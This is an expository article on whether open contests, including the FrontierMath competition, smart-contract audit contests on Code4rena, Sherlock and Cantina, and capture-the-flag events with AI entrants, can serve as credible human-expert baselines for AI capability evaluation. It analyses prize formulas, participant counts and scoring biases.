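# Using open competitive contests as human-expert baselines for AI capability evaluation

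## What a human baseline is and how contests came to supply one

A human baseline is a measurement of how people perform on a task, which evaluators use for comparison with an AI system. Expert baselines are expensive because somebody has to find the experts, pay them and keep them on the task for hours or days. Open contests seem to offer expert baselines at almost no cost, because mathematicians, programmers and security researchers have competed in public for years, often for large sums, and the organisers have kept the results. In security, the records come mainly from audit contests and bug bounties. In an audit contest, anyone may search one codebase for flaws within a time limit and share a prize pool. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay whoever first reports a valid flaw in a live system. Organisers set up both to find bugs, not to measure people, so whether the records can serve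 as a baseline for AI depends on details that a leaderboard does not show.

### Scores, averages and distributions

A benchmark score means little without a human score to compare it with. In 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini, a small reasoning model, solved five of 23 problems from FrontierMath, a benchmark of 300 mathematics questions that range from undergraduate level to ones that Fields medallists find difficult. Epoch AI, the research group that released the benchmark, held a contest to see how many of the same problems people could solve.

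Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports on a contest at MIT in which around forty strong undergraduates and subject experts competed in eight teams. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition* had advertised the event for 30 March 2025. Teams had four and a half hours and could use the internet but not generative AI. Most solved between 13% and 26% of the problems, and the average was 19%, so the model's 22% put it ahead of the average team by less than one problem. Counting a problem as solved if any of the eight teams solved it raised the human figure to about 35%. This pooled figure favours the humans because it gives them up to eight attempts at each problem and the model only one. The average probably understates human ability, since no team had an expert in all four of the advanced fields.

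Epoch AI then reweighted both figures to match the difficulty of the full benchmark and got roughly 30% and 52%. The same reweighting implied a score of about 37% for o4-mini, which had scored 19% on the full benchmark, so the adjustment is hard to trust. The contest had produced four candidate human baselines between 19% and 52%, and a journalist could truthfully have reported either that the model beat people or that it lost to them.

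A distribution of all entrants' results is more useful than any of these single numbers because it shows what share of the field a system beats and how far ahead the best people are. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, recommends giving people and systems the same tasks under the same conditions and reporting the percentage of the human sample that the system outperforms. For a demanding threshold, it uses the 99th percentile rather than the best human score, because it is difficult to put error bars on a maximum. A contest winner's score has this problem because it is a maximum. The proposed human sample is a representative set of adults with at least a secondary education. This sample suits a question about general intelligence, but an evaluator could learn almost nothing from it about whether a model matches a professional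 auditor. For that, the reference population (the group a baseline is supposed to describe) has to consist of auditors.

*What AI scores while we can still keep score* (2026) uses published results from a series of increasingly selective American school mathematics competitions to estimate how rare top scores are. At the highest level, six students a year make the US team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, and about one every two years gets a perfect score there. With a birth cohort of 4.1 million, that is one person in eight million. AI systems matched the perfect score in July 2026 under the same official grading. The scores are sound, but the rarity estimate is less reliable because it assumes that everyone who never sat the exams would have failed them. Any open contest has the same limitation, since its results describe only the people who entered.

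### How an audit contest runs

Smart contracts are programs that run on a blockchain and often control large sums of money. *PoCo* (2025) explains that developers pay for a security review, called an audit, before deploying a contract because nobody can change it afterward. In a conventional audit, two or three people read the code. Luna Tong, in *Choosing an Audit Competition*, describes a contest as a hybrid of a conventional audit and a bug bounty, with the fixed time and cost of an audit and the crowd of outsiders that a bounty attracts.

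The platform Code4rena ran more than 500 such contests. Under its rules as of early 2026, a contest began when a sponsor, the project that wanted its code examined, put up a prize pool. Under the standard terms, given in Tong's *Code4rena will run audit contests for free*, 96% of the pool was reserved for reports of high- or medium-severity flaws, and that money went back to the sponsor if nobody found any. The remaining 4% went to the three best reports on minor matters, and the judge received a separate fee.

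Anyone who had registered could then review the code, typically for one to three weeks. Entrants, whom Code4rena called wardens, filed a separate report for each serious flaw and had two hours to edit it. For contracts on Ethereum-type blockchains, most wardens had to attach a working demonstration that the flaw was real. To prevent spam, Code4rena limited the number of reports that wardens without a track record could file.

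After the deadline, an independent auditor not employed by the platform judged the reports. The judge decided whether each report was valid and of sufficient quality, and how severe the flaw was. "High" meant that assets could be stolen, lost or compromised. "Medium" meant that the flaw could disrupt the system's operation, or could cause losses only under further assumptions. The judge also grouped duplicates, which were reports of the same flaw by different entrants. Two reports counted as a single finding if they shared a root cause, meaning that one reasonable fix would remove both problems. A factually correct report could still fail at this stage for thin evidence or inflated severity.

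A 48-hour appeal window followed. The sponsor and any wardens who had verified their identity and filed at least one finding could comment, but they could not introduce new evidence. After that, the judge's decision was final. Contests on code already in use skipped the appeal by default. Code4rena divided the money using a formula that favoured severe and rare findings, and usually published a report of the accepted flaws together with all the submissions.

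*SPECA* (2026) reports on a four-week contest on Fusaka, an upgrade to the Ethereum network, with $2 million at stake and eleven separate programs to examine. Entrants filed 366 submissions, and the organisers counted 101 valid issues. The contest graded severity by the share of the network a flaw could disrupt, with "high" starting above 33%. Code4rena defines "high" differently, so anyone pooling results across platforms first has to account for differences in severity ratings.

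A bug bounty has no closing date and no defined group of entrants. Code4rena's own bounties accepted only serious flaws, required a $25 deposit with each report, and left the first judgment to the sponsor, who also paid the rewards. The Block's *Web3 bug bounty platform Immunefi surpasses $100 million in ethical hacker payouts* (2024) reports that Immunefi had paid out over $100 million for some 3,000 reports by June 2024. By Immunefi's count of its 593 programmes, 61.4% of those live for at least a year had confirmed a critical flaw, as had 93.9% of those live for at least five years. The share rises partly because a programme stays in the count once it has confirmed one critical flaw. But the figures also show that people still find such flaws years after a system goes live, and there is no common period over which to compare one searcher with another.

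Capture-the-flag contests (CTFs) are much easier to score than audit contests. The organisers prepare hacking puzzles that each hide a secret string, and entrants prove they have solved a puzzle by submitting its string. The answers are fixed before the contest starts, and a machine can check them. In an audit contest, nobody knows at the start how many flaws the code contains, and the answer key is the list of flaws that entrants found and judges accepted. CTFs are less realistic, however, because each puzzle is designed to have a solution, while ordinary code may have no flaw to find.

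### Code4rena, 2021 to 2026

Code4rena says it invented the audit contest in 2021. The investment firm Paradigm bought $6 million of its tokens in 2023, and the security company Zellic acquired the platform in August 2024, as reported in The Block's *Zellic acquires Paradigm-backed smart contract audit platform Code4rena* (2024). Tong is Zellic's chief executive, so Tong's two articles on contests come from someone whose company sells contests. Zellic later eliminated Code4rena's platform fee. Tong argued that contest software is a commodity and that Zellic made its money from private audits.

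API Evangelist's *Code4rena* gives final totals of more than 512 audits, 16,600 researchers and 26,898 findings, 1,607 of them high severity. However, QuickNode's *Code4rena by Zellic* describes the 16,600 as registered wardens, and registering took little more than an email address and a chat account. An earlier count on Code4rena's home page listed 455 audits, 10,409 registered wardens and 25,152 findings. Between the two counts, registrations rose by 59%, audits by 13% and findings by 7%. The comparison is rough because several wardens can share one finding, but most of the newcomers seem to have contributed little.

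ThreatCluster's *Immunefi Takes Over Code4rena's Bug Bounty Clients Amid Shutdown* (2026) dates the announcement of Code4rena's closure to 13 May 2026 and adds that the company would first complete the contests and bounties already under way. TodayOnChain's *Immunefi to absorb Code4rena bug bounty customers after shutdown decision*, a summary of The Block's report, mentions a surge of thefts and shrinking deposits in decentralised finance as background to the closure, but not as a reason given by the company. Immunefi's statement in AMBCrypto's *Immunefi takes over Code4rena’s ‘wardens’* (2026) covers only the bounty customers, which leaves open who will look after the contest archive.

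Much research uses that archive. *Understanding Inconsistent State Update Vulnerabilities in Smart Contracts* (2025) drew on 352 Code4rena contests held between April 2021 and October 2024, and called the platform the only suitable source for its purpose. *On the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) turned the reports into a corpus for testing and tuning language models. The best-known use is EVMbench, a test of how well AI agents find, repair and exploit smart-contract flaws. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) counts 117 flaws from 40 audits, most of them contests. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) counts 120 from 40 Code4rena repositories, and resolving the difference requires the original reports.

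After the closure, no new contests will be added to the record these users rely on, so a model trained on data from late 2026 may have seen any part of it. It will also get harder to find someone who can answer questions that the published pages leave open. The rules also changed over the years. Before 9 January 2026, for instance, only wardens with a special role from Code4rena could take part in appeals, and the study of 352 contests describes competitions of three to seven days, while the later rules give one to three weeks. A result is hard to interpret without the rules in force that month, so it would be prudent to save copies of both. The contest format has survived. *Shuttle* (2026) tested an AI auditing workflow using a public contest that ended in November 2026, with 896 submitting researchers and a $50,000 pool.

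### Five conditions for a credible baseline

A contest result is a credible human baseline to the extent that it meets five conditions: the reference population is known, the entrants' effort is known, humans and AI systems do the same task, the scoring treats them alike, and the human entrants' use of AI is known. Parts of this are already in reporting standards such as *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), which calls for evaluators to report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and how long they had.

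The reference population is harder to define than it appears from a leaderboard. Tong cites a $1.2 million contest that its platform advertised as having 573 participants, of whom 58 submitted a valid finding. Someone who came 58th was in about the top tenth of the field by the first count and last by the second. An AI system that placed 58th could be described in either way.

Contest results usually don't show how much effort each entrant made. Epoch AI's mathematicians had one afternoon of known length, but an audit contest's closing date only limits the hours an auditor could have spent. Runtime Verification (2024) counted ten contests running at once on the five main platforms and pointed out that no leading auditor could examine all ten in a meaningful way. A strong auditor's poor result may therefore reflect two weeks of unsuccessful work or a single evening of light effort.

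The humans and the AI also need the same task, which for Burnell and colleagues includes the same instructions, response format and access to tools. Code4rena's wardens could often ask the sponsor's developers questions, whereas *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* describes EVMbench's agents as working in a sealed container without internet access.

Differences in scoring can favor either the wardens or the agent. A contest judge considers any flaw a warden reports, including one that nobody expected. EVMbench's detection test checks whether an agent finds the flaws that human auditors found, and OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot reliably tell whether an additional issue is a real flaw that people missed or a false alarm. An agent therefore gets no credit for finding real flaws that the auditors missed. But a test that counts only the known flaws found does not penalize the agent for false alarms,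 whereas a warden who filed many bad reports risked suspension.

The last condition is which tools the human contestants may use. Epoch AI barred generative AI from its contest. Code4rena strongly discouraged wardens from submitting chatbot output but let them use automated tools for a first pass. It also ran Zellic's AI auditor, V12, on every contest's code and posted the findings, typically within the first two days. Wardens could not earn anything for flaws on V12's list. The leaderboard of such a contest therefore ranks people by the flaws they found that the AI had missed, and they had access to the AI's report while looking.

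## How prize rules turn findings into rankings

V12's list was one of the rules that determined a Code4rena ranking, but the award formula mattered more. Anyone who treats a place on the leaderboard as a measure of skill is assuming that the formula rewards skill.

### Code4rena's award rule

In its final version, Code4rena's rule gave each of the n entrants who reported the same High finding

10 × 0.85^(n−1) / n shares,

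and each of the n entrants who reported the same Medium finding

3 × 0.85^(n−1) / n shares.

Dividing by n splits a finding's value equally among its n finders. The factor 0.85^(n−1) shrinks the value before the split, so a High is worth 10 shares in total if one person finds it, 8.5 if two do and about 2.3 if ten do. Code4rena paid out the pool in proportion to shares, so the money a finding lost when several people found it went to the finders of other flaws. If a contest turned up only one flaw, the shrinking made no difference and its finders split the whole pool.

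The report that the judge chose for publication earned its author 30% more shares, so a High found by only one entrant earned 13 shares. Two bonuses, each worth 10% of the money for serious flaws, went to the top competitors. The Hunter bonus rewarded rare finds. Its score counted only flaws with fewer than five finders and gave 10/n for a High and 3/n for a Medium. The Gatherer bonus rewarded breadth. Its score was ten times the fraction of all Highs that the entrant had found, plus three times the fraction of all Mediums.

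Judges could also give a report 25%, 50% or 75% credit, usually because it missed the worst consequence of the flaw. Partial reports still counted fully toward n. Before April 2024, partial credit reduced only the recipient's pay. Under the later rule, the lost credit went to the other finders of the same flaw, so an entrant's pay depended in part on how well rivals had written it up.

Code4rena published a sample calculation with one high-severity finding reported by one person and another reported by 19 people. The solo finder received 4,798.84 USDC (a token pegged to the dollar), or 96% of the money, while an ordinary full-credit member of the group of 19 received 17.05 USDC.

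Code4rena designed the rule to reward unique discoveries and to resist Sybil attacks, in which one person enters under several names. Someone who is the only one to find a High-severity flaw but reports it from two accounts earns 4.25 shares on each, for a total of 8.5 instead of 10. The rule also encourages people to form teams, since two friends who report the same flaw separately earn 8.5 shares between them but would earn 10 as a team. An "entrant" in the records may therefore be several people.

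The protection against duplicate accounts is incomplete. Drastic Watermelon (2025) calculated in *The Sybilooor's Guide to Audit Competition Math* that using extra accounts loses money if nobody else found the flaw, but can make money if somebody did. Code4rena nearly halved the largest possible gain when it lowered its factor from 0.9 to 0.85, but did not eliminate it. Entrants rarely know how many duplicates to expect, and identity checks make the scheme risky. When someone does use extra accounts, the records include a fake entrant, and everyone who honestly found the same flaw gets a lower score.

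Under this formula, an entrant who finds fewer flaws can rank far above one who finds more. Suppose a contest has six Highs. One entrant finds five of them, and nine other people also find each of those five. Each find earns the entrant 0.23 shares, for a total of about 1.16. A second entrant finds only the sixth High, which nobody else finds, and earns 10 shares, or 13 with the bonus for the published report. If nobody else finds all five of the first entrant's Highs, the Gatherer bonus narrows the gap. When each entrant receives one of the two 10% bonuses and the rest of the money is split by basic shares, the first entrant gets about 14% of the total and the second about 47%.

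Real contests produced similar results. Code4rena's documentation lists the awards for Numoen, a January 2023 contest that used the older factor of 0.9. Eleven wardens shared 42,500 USDC for seven serious flaws. The winner found three of the seven and took 59% of the money. The warden in second place found only one flaw, a Medium that nobody else reported, and earned 5,285 USDC. Two wardens who each found two flaws that others also reported came fourth and seventh, earning 1,960 and 1,631 USDC.

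### Rules on other platforms

Sherlock and Cantina, two rival platforms, use the same kind of formula with different numbers. Sherlock's *How to Score Issue Points in a Contest* gives 5 points for a High and 1 for a Medium, multiplied by 0.9^(n−1) / n, where n is the number of finders. Lesser flaws earn nothing. Cantina gives 10 points for a High and 3 for a Medium, but its documentation is inconsistent about duplicates. One page divides the points by 1 + 0.8 × (n−1), which would give each of two finders of a High 5.6 points, but the worked figure on that page is 4.5. The other page gives the multiplier as 0.9^(n−1), without dividing by n. The worked figures on both pages fit Sherlock's multiplier, so the table below assumes Cantina uses it too.

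| Platform | Solo High | High with two finders, each | High with ten finders, each | Solo Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code4rena | 10 | 4.25 | 0.23 | 3 |
| Sherlock | 5 | 2.25 | 0.19 | 1 |
| Cantina | 10 | 4.5 | 0.39 | 3 |

The severity weights alone can reverse a ranking. An entrant with four solo Mediums beats an entrant with one solo High on Code4rena, by 12 shares to 10, but loses on Sherlock, by 4 points to 5. Combining placements from the two platforms therefore mixes two different weightings of Highs relative to Mediums.

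Other contest designers have also made points depend on how many competitors find the same flaw or solve the same puzzle. AgentArena, a platform where AI agents compete, starts a high-severity finding at 16 points and a medium-severity one at 8, then subtracts one point for each duplicate (*Reward Distribution*). That reduction is much smaller than under Code4rena's rule, where a single duplicate reduces the first finder's shares by more than half. The rCTF software for capture-the-flag contests lets organisers lower a puzzle's value as more teams solve it (*Scoring providers*).

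### What contest theory predicts

*Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) models how such prizes affect who enters. A sponsor invites n people to look for one hidden object, such as a software flaw, and each person decides only whether to search. Searching costs each person a different, private amount, and the model treats a low cost as a sign of ability. Each searcher finds the object with probability q, and one of the finders, drawn at random, wins the prize V.

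In equilibrium, people search if their cost is no higher than a cut-off c*. A person exactly at the cut-off expects to break even:

c* = V × P / (n × F(c*)).

Here P is the probability that somebody finds the object, and F(c*) is the share of people whose costs fall below the cut-off. The denominator is the expected number of searchers, so P divided by it is one searcher's chance of winning. A bigger prize raises the cut-off and draws in people with higher costs. Inviting more people lowers the cut-off, because each searcher has more rivals.

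A larger crowd can therefore be less likely to find the object. In one of the paper's examples, where searching is burdensome for nearly everyone, the chance of success falls from 31.1% with two people to 29.2% with four, then rises again as more join. This happens only if the object is fairly easy to find, and when the search is hard enough, adding people always raises the chance of success.

The model also predicts that most of a large crowd will stay out. If costs are spread evenly between 0.25 and 1.25, the prize is 1 and q is one half, then as the sponsor invites more people, the expected number of searchers levels off at about 3.2 and the chance of success at about 80%. Tong's contest, with 573 advertised participants and 58 successful ones, looks a little like this, although nobody knows how many of the other 515 tried. This matters for a baseline because people stay out when searching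 costs more than they expect to win, so those who stay out are not a random sample.

Theoretical models differ on how best to divide the prize. Gersbach and colleagues find that giving everything to one winner draws the most searchers. Sarne and Lepioshkin (2017), whose work they build on, reached the same result in a model where entrants learn how good their work is only after entering. Ghosh and Kleinberg (2016) assumed that entrants know this in advance, and found that a fixed number of equal prizes draws the most entrants. Auditors probably fall between these two assumptions, since they know their own record but not what the code contains.

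Tenth place in one contest can reflect a quite different level of skill from tenth place in another, because strong competitors may not spread evenly across contests. DiPalantino and Vojnovic (2009) found that when several contests run at once, entrants sort themselves by skill, with the most skilled competing for the largest rewards. Archak and Sundararajan (2009) found that only the most skilled entrants matter as a contest grows very large. The practical guide *Words of Wisdom*, however, tells experienced auditors to choose less crowded contests, such as those with complex code, unfamiliar languages or heavy mathematics.

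These models simplify a great deal. An audit contest has many flaws to find, and auditors choose how long to search. Taylor (1995) comes closer to modeling that choice, because its entrants pay to enter and then decide whether to pay for further attempts.

Consensys Diligence's *Diving deep into Audit Contests Analytics and Economics* (2024) provides some evidence from real contests. It analyzes about three years of Code4rena results and calculates, for each contest, the smallest group of entrants who together found every flaw. The average number of successful entrants nearly doubled over the period, but the size of this smallest group stayed about the same, so much of the growth in the field produced duplicate findings. The data do not show that a bigger crowd finds less, because extra entrants still added some findings and nobody could have picked the smallest group before the contest.

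### Behaviour that the rules encourage

An auditor who expects nine other people to report a High can earn 0.23 shares from it, while a Medium that nobody else finds earns 3 shares. The auditor therefore has reason to look for the Medium and perhaps skip writing up the High, especially if the report needs a working demonstration. The archive doesn't record flaws that people noticed but left out, so recall calculated from it is a lower limit on what they saw, and probably understates it most for easy flaws. An AI agent told to report everything could beat skilled auditors on those flaws simply because it had a reason to report them.

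Rarity is also an unreliable sign of difficulty. A flaw may have only one finder because it took unusual insight or because only one person looked at that part of the code, and the award under the formula is the same in both cases.

The rules may also encourage people to stop early. Runtime Verification argues that auditors look for severe bugs in their own specialty and then move on, so some code may get no thorough review. A common minor flaw can pay each finder less than a dollar. The company sells conventional audits, and its argument is based on incentives rather than measurement, but it is consistent with the prize formulas. If the argument is right, an agent that reads every file may outscore a person who read a third of them and had no financial incentive to read the rest. Sponsors would benefit from the agent's wider coverage, but its higher score would be weak evidence that it is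 better at recognising a flaw in code that both have read.

Sherlock partly makes up for this by paying the lead auditor of a contest a fixed fee. Sherlock (2026) lists weekly rates of 7,500 to 12,500 USDC, depending on rank, and a lead who finishes outside the top ten can lose a quarter of the fee. The fee also covers helping with judging and checking the fixes, so it pays for more than search time. Still, an evaluator can be more confident that a lead made a serious attempt than that an ordinary entrant did.

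Sherlock also lets other entrants exclude a contest from their ranking and stay eligible for prize money, if they say so before the contest ends. This protects people who turned out to be busy. It helps a baseline by removing some half-hearted attempts from the ranking, but it can also remove serious ones, because an auditor who has worked hard for two weeks and found nothing can use the same option.

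Entrants are also tempted to overstate severity. Raising a Medium to a High multiplies its value by more than three on Code4rena and by five on Sherlock, and raising a minor flaw to a Medium can earn a payout where there would have been none. Code4rena's judges could reject a report with a clearly inflated rating, and Cantina fines entrants $100 for an appeal that fails. But Code4rena's precision score, "signal" (the share of an entrant's High and Medium reports that judges accepted), left out reports that the judge had downgraded to minor. An entrant could therefore overstate several minor flaws without hurting the score, as long as the judge downgraded the reports instead of rejecting them. An evaluator who counts every downgraded report as a false alarm will make such entrants look less accurate than they are, since the flaws were real and only the severity ratings were wrong.

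Limits on reports distort the records in the other direction. An entrant with no track record, or with a signal below 0.2, could file only one report per contest, or two after proving their identity and supplying tax details. A newcomer who found six serious flaws could therefore report at most two. Verified entrants with a signal of at least 0.4 had no limit. Under these rules, the limit accounts for part of the difference in recall between newcomers and established auditors. An agent tested on the same code afterward does not face that limit.

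### Earnings, recall and precision

In the contest with six Highs, who ranks first depends on the measure used. The entrant with the solo High ranks first by earnings, and the entrant with the five common Highs ranks first by recall, with 83% against 17%. If both had also filed as many false reports as true ones, a third entrant who filed a single report, on one of the common Highs, would rank first by precision, with 100%. That third entrant would have earned 0.23 shares and missed five of the six flaws.

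Earnings are the worst of these measures for comparing people with AI, because they depend on what everybody else found as well as what the entrant found. They are easy to look up, though, and they reflect something sponsors value, since a flaw that only one person found might otherwise have reached the live system. Career earnings also depend on the size of the prize pools. Consensys Diligence instead ranked auditors with TrueSkill, a rating system that treats each contest as a match between its entrants. Sherlock makes a similar correction by offering more points in contests whose entrants have higher past scores. Both methods help account for strong and weak fields across many contests, but neither changes how Sherlock or Code4rena scores findings within a contest.

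Recall does not fall when another person finds the same flaw. It also shows that a contestant can place high while missing most of the flaws. An intern at the security company Zealynx describes on its blog coming eighth in a Sherlock contest after finding three of the nine flaws. But plain recall gives High and Medium flaws equal weight, and it can count only flaws on the answer key.

Precision matters because someone has to read the invalid reports, and Sherlock says it receives hundreds of them in every contest. It withholds payment from anyone whose share of valid reports is below 20%, so an entrant can still be paid when four out of five of their reports are invalid. Precision is useful alongside recall, but it is misleading on its own because entrants can easily raise it by reporting only what they are sure of, and it doesn't measure what they missed.

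### Adding an AI to a past contest

A common way to compare an AI with contest entrants is to run it on a past contest's code and work out where it would have finished. But rank in these contests depends on who else entered, so adding the AI can change the order of the original entrants. If the AI also finds the solo High from the earlier example, n goes from one to two, and the human finder's basic shares fall from 10 to 4.25. Another entrant with two solo Mediums, worth 6 shares, then moves ahead of that person, even though neither of them did anything differently.

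Skipping this step and comparing the AI's finds with the published payouts would credit both the AI and the human with 10 shares for the High, more than twice what either would have earned. VPNCentral's *OpenAI Launches EVMbench* lists audit rewards alongside recall as part of EVMbench's detection score. If those rewards are the sums paid in the original contests, an agent that matches a solo find is credited with the full solo payout, even though the finding would have had two finders if the agent had competed.

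The ranking can be recalculated to include an AI, but this requires guessing what the judge would have done. Suppose that an AI in the Numoen contest had reported only one of the seven flaws, the Medium that put its sole finder in second place. If the judge still chose the human's report for publication, the human would tie for second and the AI for fifth. If the judge preferred the AI's report, the AI would tie for second and the human for fifth.

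The result also depends on how many AIs the evaluator adds at once. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* counts 14 agent configurations in the original benchmark, built on eight models. Suppose every configuration found the solo High. If the evaluator added each one to the contest separately, each would earn 4.25 shares. If the evaluator added all 14 together, the 15 finders would earn 0.07 shares each, so the human's discovery would be worth less than a fortieth of a solo Medium. Either method is reasonable, but the evaluator has to state which one they used.

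An AI that discovers a new flaw is scored too low. A valid High that no human reported would have earned 10 shares in the contest, more than eight times as much as the five common Highs together, but the AI gets nothing for a flaw missing from the answer key. The key also depends on who entered. Consensys Diligence found that when one of the ten highest-rated auditors had a valid finding in a contest, that auditor's solo finds made up 8.9% of the contest's value on average, with a High counting for 9 and a Medium for 3. Without that auditor, those flaws would have been missing from the key. The figure is probably somewhat high for strong auditors in general, because the study picked the top ten using the same contests and left out contests in which they found nothing.

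Finally, the people in the old contest did not know that they would be competing with an AI. Gersbach and colleagues consider an added expert who searches whatever the cost, much like an agent that an evaluator has already paid to run. The expert deters more of the other searchers than an ordinary entrant of equal skill would. In their example, two people have a 31.1% chance of finding the object between them, and adding an expert with about an 11% chance of finding it lowers the overall chance to 29.2%. A stronger expert can more than make up for the people who stay away. In a live audit contest, auditors might also stay but look for the kinds of flaw that they expect the AI to miss. A replay holds their behaviour fixed, so it places the AI in a contest that people would have entered somewhat differently had they known about the AI.

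## Who enters and what the spread of skill looks like

A placement compares an AI system with whoever entered the contest. To interpret it, an evaluator has to know how many people tried and how much their ability varied. Organisers count participants in several ways, so the same result can be a top-5% finish by one count and a top-13% finish by another.

### Two hacking contests with AI entrants

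In March 2025 the research group Palisade Research ran AI tracks at two capture-the-flag contests. It wanted to know whether outside teams competing for prizes would get better performance from AI models through prompting, tooling and tuning, which is called elicitation, than a single laboratory does. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) gives unusually complete figures on the entrants, although the AI agents are long out of date.

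The first contest, AI vs. Humans, offered 20 puzzles over 48 hours and $7,500 in prizes. To make it easy for agents to take part, Palisade let entrants solve every puzzle on their own machines, and the organisers aimed for a difficulty at which one of their older agents would solve about half. Of the 403 teams that registered, 158 were active, meaning they solved at least one puzzle, and six of those were AI teams. The best agent, CAI, solved 19 puzzles and came 20th, in the top 5% of registered teams and the top 13% of active ones.

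The second contest, Cyber Apocalypse, was an annual event with 62 puzzles over several days. It drew 8,129 human teams with 18,369 players, and 3,994 of the teams solved at least one puzzle. CAI solved 20 and came 859th. Petrov and Volkov round this rank to the top 10% and conclude that the best AI outperformed 90% of humans, although the leaderboard ranked teams, which averaged 2.3 registered players.

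| Contest | Agent | Puzzles solved | Rank | Position among registered teams | Position among active teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs. Humans | CAI | 19 of 20 | 20 | top 5.0% | top 12.7% |
| AI vs. Humans | Palisade Claude Code | 19 of 20 | 21 | top 5.2% | top 13.3% |
| AI vs. Humans | Palisade React&Plan | 14 of 20 | 66 | top 16.4% | top 41.8% |
| Cyber Apocalypse | CAI | 20 of 62 | 859 | top 10.6% | top 21.5% |
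| Cyber Apocalypse | Palisade Claude Code | 5 of 62 | 2,496 | top 30.7% | top 62.5% |
| Cyber Apocalypse | Palisade React&Plan | 2 of 62 | 3,199 | top 39.4% | top 80.1% |

In the second contest, Palisade's Claude Code agent finished in the top third of registered teams but in the bottom half of active ones. React&Plan reached the top 40% of registered teams by solving two puzzles. Both agents did badly because about two thirds of the puzzles required interaction with a remote machine, and Palisade had not built its tooling for that.

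The registered count includes teams that never opened a puzzle, and the active count excludes teams that tried but solved nothing. The agent's percentile among teams that made an attempt therefore lies between the percentiles these two counts give. An evaluator can report both as a range, which for CAI in the second contest is the top 11% to the top 21.5%.

The puzzles in the first contest barely separated the top teams. At least 33 teams, a fifth of the active field, solved 19 or more of the 20 puzzles. The teams ranked 20th to 33rd all solved 19, so only speed decided their order. Palisade asked some of the fastest human teams how they had kept pace with the agents, and they credited long experience as competitive players. The contest therefore included seasoned competitors, but it was too easy to show how much better they were than the teams below them.

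The AI teams were also self-selected. Palisade invited nine start-ups that build hacking agents, and none accepted. The start-up behind CAI approached Palisade on its own and had spent about 500 hours developing its tooling. An individual entrant spent 17 hours and solved the same number of puzzles, 19. Reporting only the best of seven agents gives the AI side seven chances at a good rank. The median agent came 33rd, in the top 8% of registered teams or the top 21% of active ones.

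### Timing only the people who succeed

Petrov and Volkov also used the second contest to estimate a time horizon, a measure devised by the AI evaluation group METR. It is how long people take to do tasks that an AI completes half the time. They timed people from first opening a puzzle to submitting its solution, and estimated the horizon at about one hour.

The paper is unclear about which people the hour refers to. Its text attributes the hour to a median participant, but the caption of the accompanying chart refers to the top 1% of human teams. Petrov and Volkov also recalculated the horizon with different shares of the leading teams counted as experts, and report that it stayed at a similar order of magnitude. This is somewhat reassuring, but estimates of the same order of magnitude can still differ several-fold.

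The timing method also leaves out teams that never solve a puzzle, because they have no solving time. Suppose ten teams attempt a hard puzzle. Three solve it, after one, two and three hours, and the other seven give up after eight. The median solving time is two hours, even though most teams failed to solve the puzzle in eight. On hard puzzles, the recorded times come mostly from the strongest teams, so they understate how long an ordinary team would need, and the resulting horizon is too short as a measure of ordinary teams' work.

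Other errors work in both directions. The clock keeps running while people sleep, eat or work on a different puzzle, which makes the horizon too long. If teammates share a puzzle, an hour on the clock may represent several hours of work, which makes the horizon too short. Restricting the sample to top teams leaves fewer missing times, because those teams solve more of the puzzles. But it also selects teams partly for their speed in the same contest, since speed breaks ties. The one-hour figure is a rough estimate for March 2025, and it is hard to tell whether it is too high or too low.

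### How many people take part in an audit contest

The gap between registered and active entrants seems to be wider in audit contests than in hacking contests. In Palisade's two hacking contests, 39% and 49% of registered teams solved at least one puzzle. Tong describes an audit contest with 573 advertised participants in which only 10% had a valid finding, and another in which the organiser claimed 601 participants but only about 50 scored more than one point. Tong was criticising rival platforms and had reason to choose bad examples. Hacking contests also usually include some easy puzzles, which raises the share of teams that solve something.

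"Participant" can mean someone who signed up, someone who filed a report or someone who filed a valid report. *Shuttle* uses the second definition for its count of 896 submitting researchers. On Cantina, one auditor's profile lists a first place out of 393, a fourth out of 433 and a ninth out of 624. Cantina also ranks entrants with no findings, who took all the places from 58 to 71 on one of its leaderboards. Ninth out of 624 is in the top 1.4% of everyone listed, but if a tenth of them had a valid finding, as in Tong's first example, it is in roughly the top 14% of those who did.

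The number of entrants also varies greatly between codebases. Code4rena advertised an average of more than 100 researchers per audit, but its *zkSync Era System Contracts contest Findings & Analysis Report* (2023) lists 19 contributors and its *zkSync Era Findings & Analysis Report* (2024) lists 26. Both contests covered the internals of zkSync Era, a network that processes transactions for Ethereum. Difficult code may have kept the numbers down, though the lists include only people who contributed reports, and the advertised average may be based on a looser count. Tenth place out of 26 could be a better result than tenth out of 896 if the 26 were mostly specialists.

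Across Code4rena, Consensys Diligence found that the number of people with a finding in each contest grew by about 1.2 a month. That figure is an average of month-to-month changes, which depends only on the first and last months, so an unusual month at either end would distort it. The data also omit the people who submitted many of the minor findings.

In 2023, Code4rena entrants filed 31,512 reports on 114 projects, and judges accepted 7,008 (22%) as High or Medium severity (Code4rena, 2024). The total seems to include reports on minor matters, so the remaining 78% were not all wrong. The platform paid 1,323 people that year.

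None of these totals shows what share of serious attempts ended with nothing. Code4rena also published a file of findings so that outsiders could reconstruct the awards, but it includes only valid findings. It omits people who read the code for two weeks and found nothing, as well as people who registered and never looked. A distribution of human results built from this file would start at one finding and leave out the bottom of the field.

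### How concentrated the earnings are

The largest prize in these records came from a contest on zkSync Era in October 2023. zkSync announced a pool of $1.1 million for three weeks of searching and called it the largest competition of its kind. An auditor known as xuwinnie won $502,042, or 46% of the pool. According to Code4rena's interview *XuWinnie*, the winner found five high-severity vulnerabilities, including four that nobody else found. Code4rena's formula pays far more for solo findings, so the prize reflects both the winner's ability and what everyone else missed.

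According to the interview, xuwinnie also did not know Rust, the language the code was written in, before the contest was announced, and read its official documentation to prepare. An evaluator recruiting experts by credentials might have rejected this auditor.

Some contests are less lopsided. In Cantina's *Euler / Euler-v2*, the winner earned $28,026 and the entrant in 15th place earned $13,669, almost half as much. In Cantina's *Curvance / curvance*, the winner earned $39,091 for 18 serious findings and the runner-up earned $37,711 for 26. Earnings from the Euler contest would therefore suggest a large group of entrants with nearly equal skill, rather than the single standout suggested by the zkSync contest.

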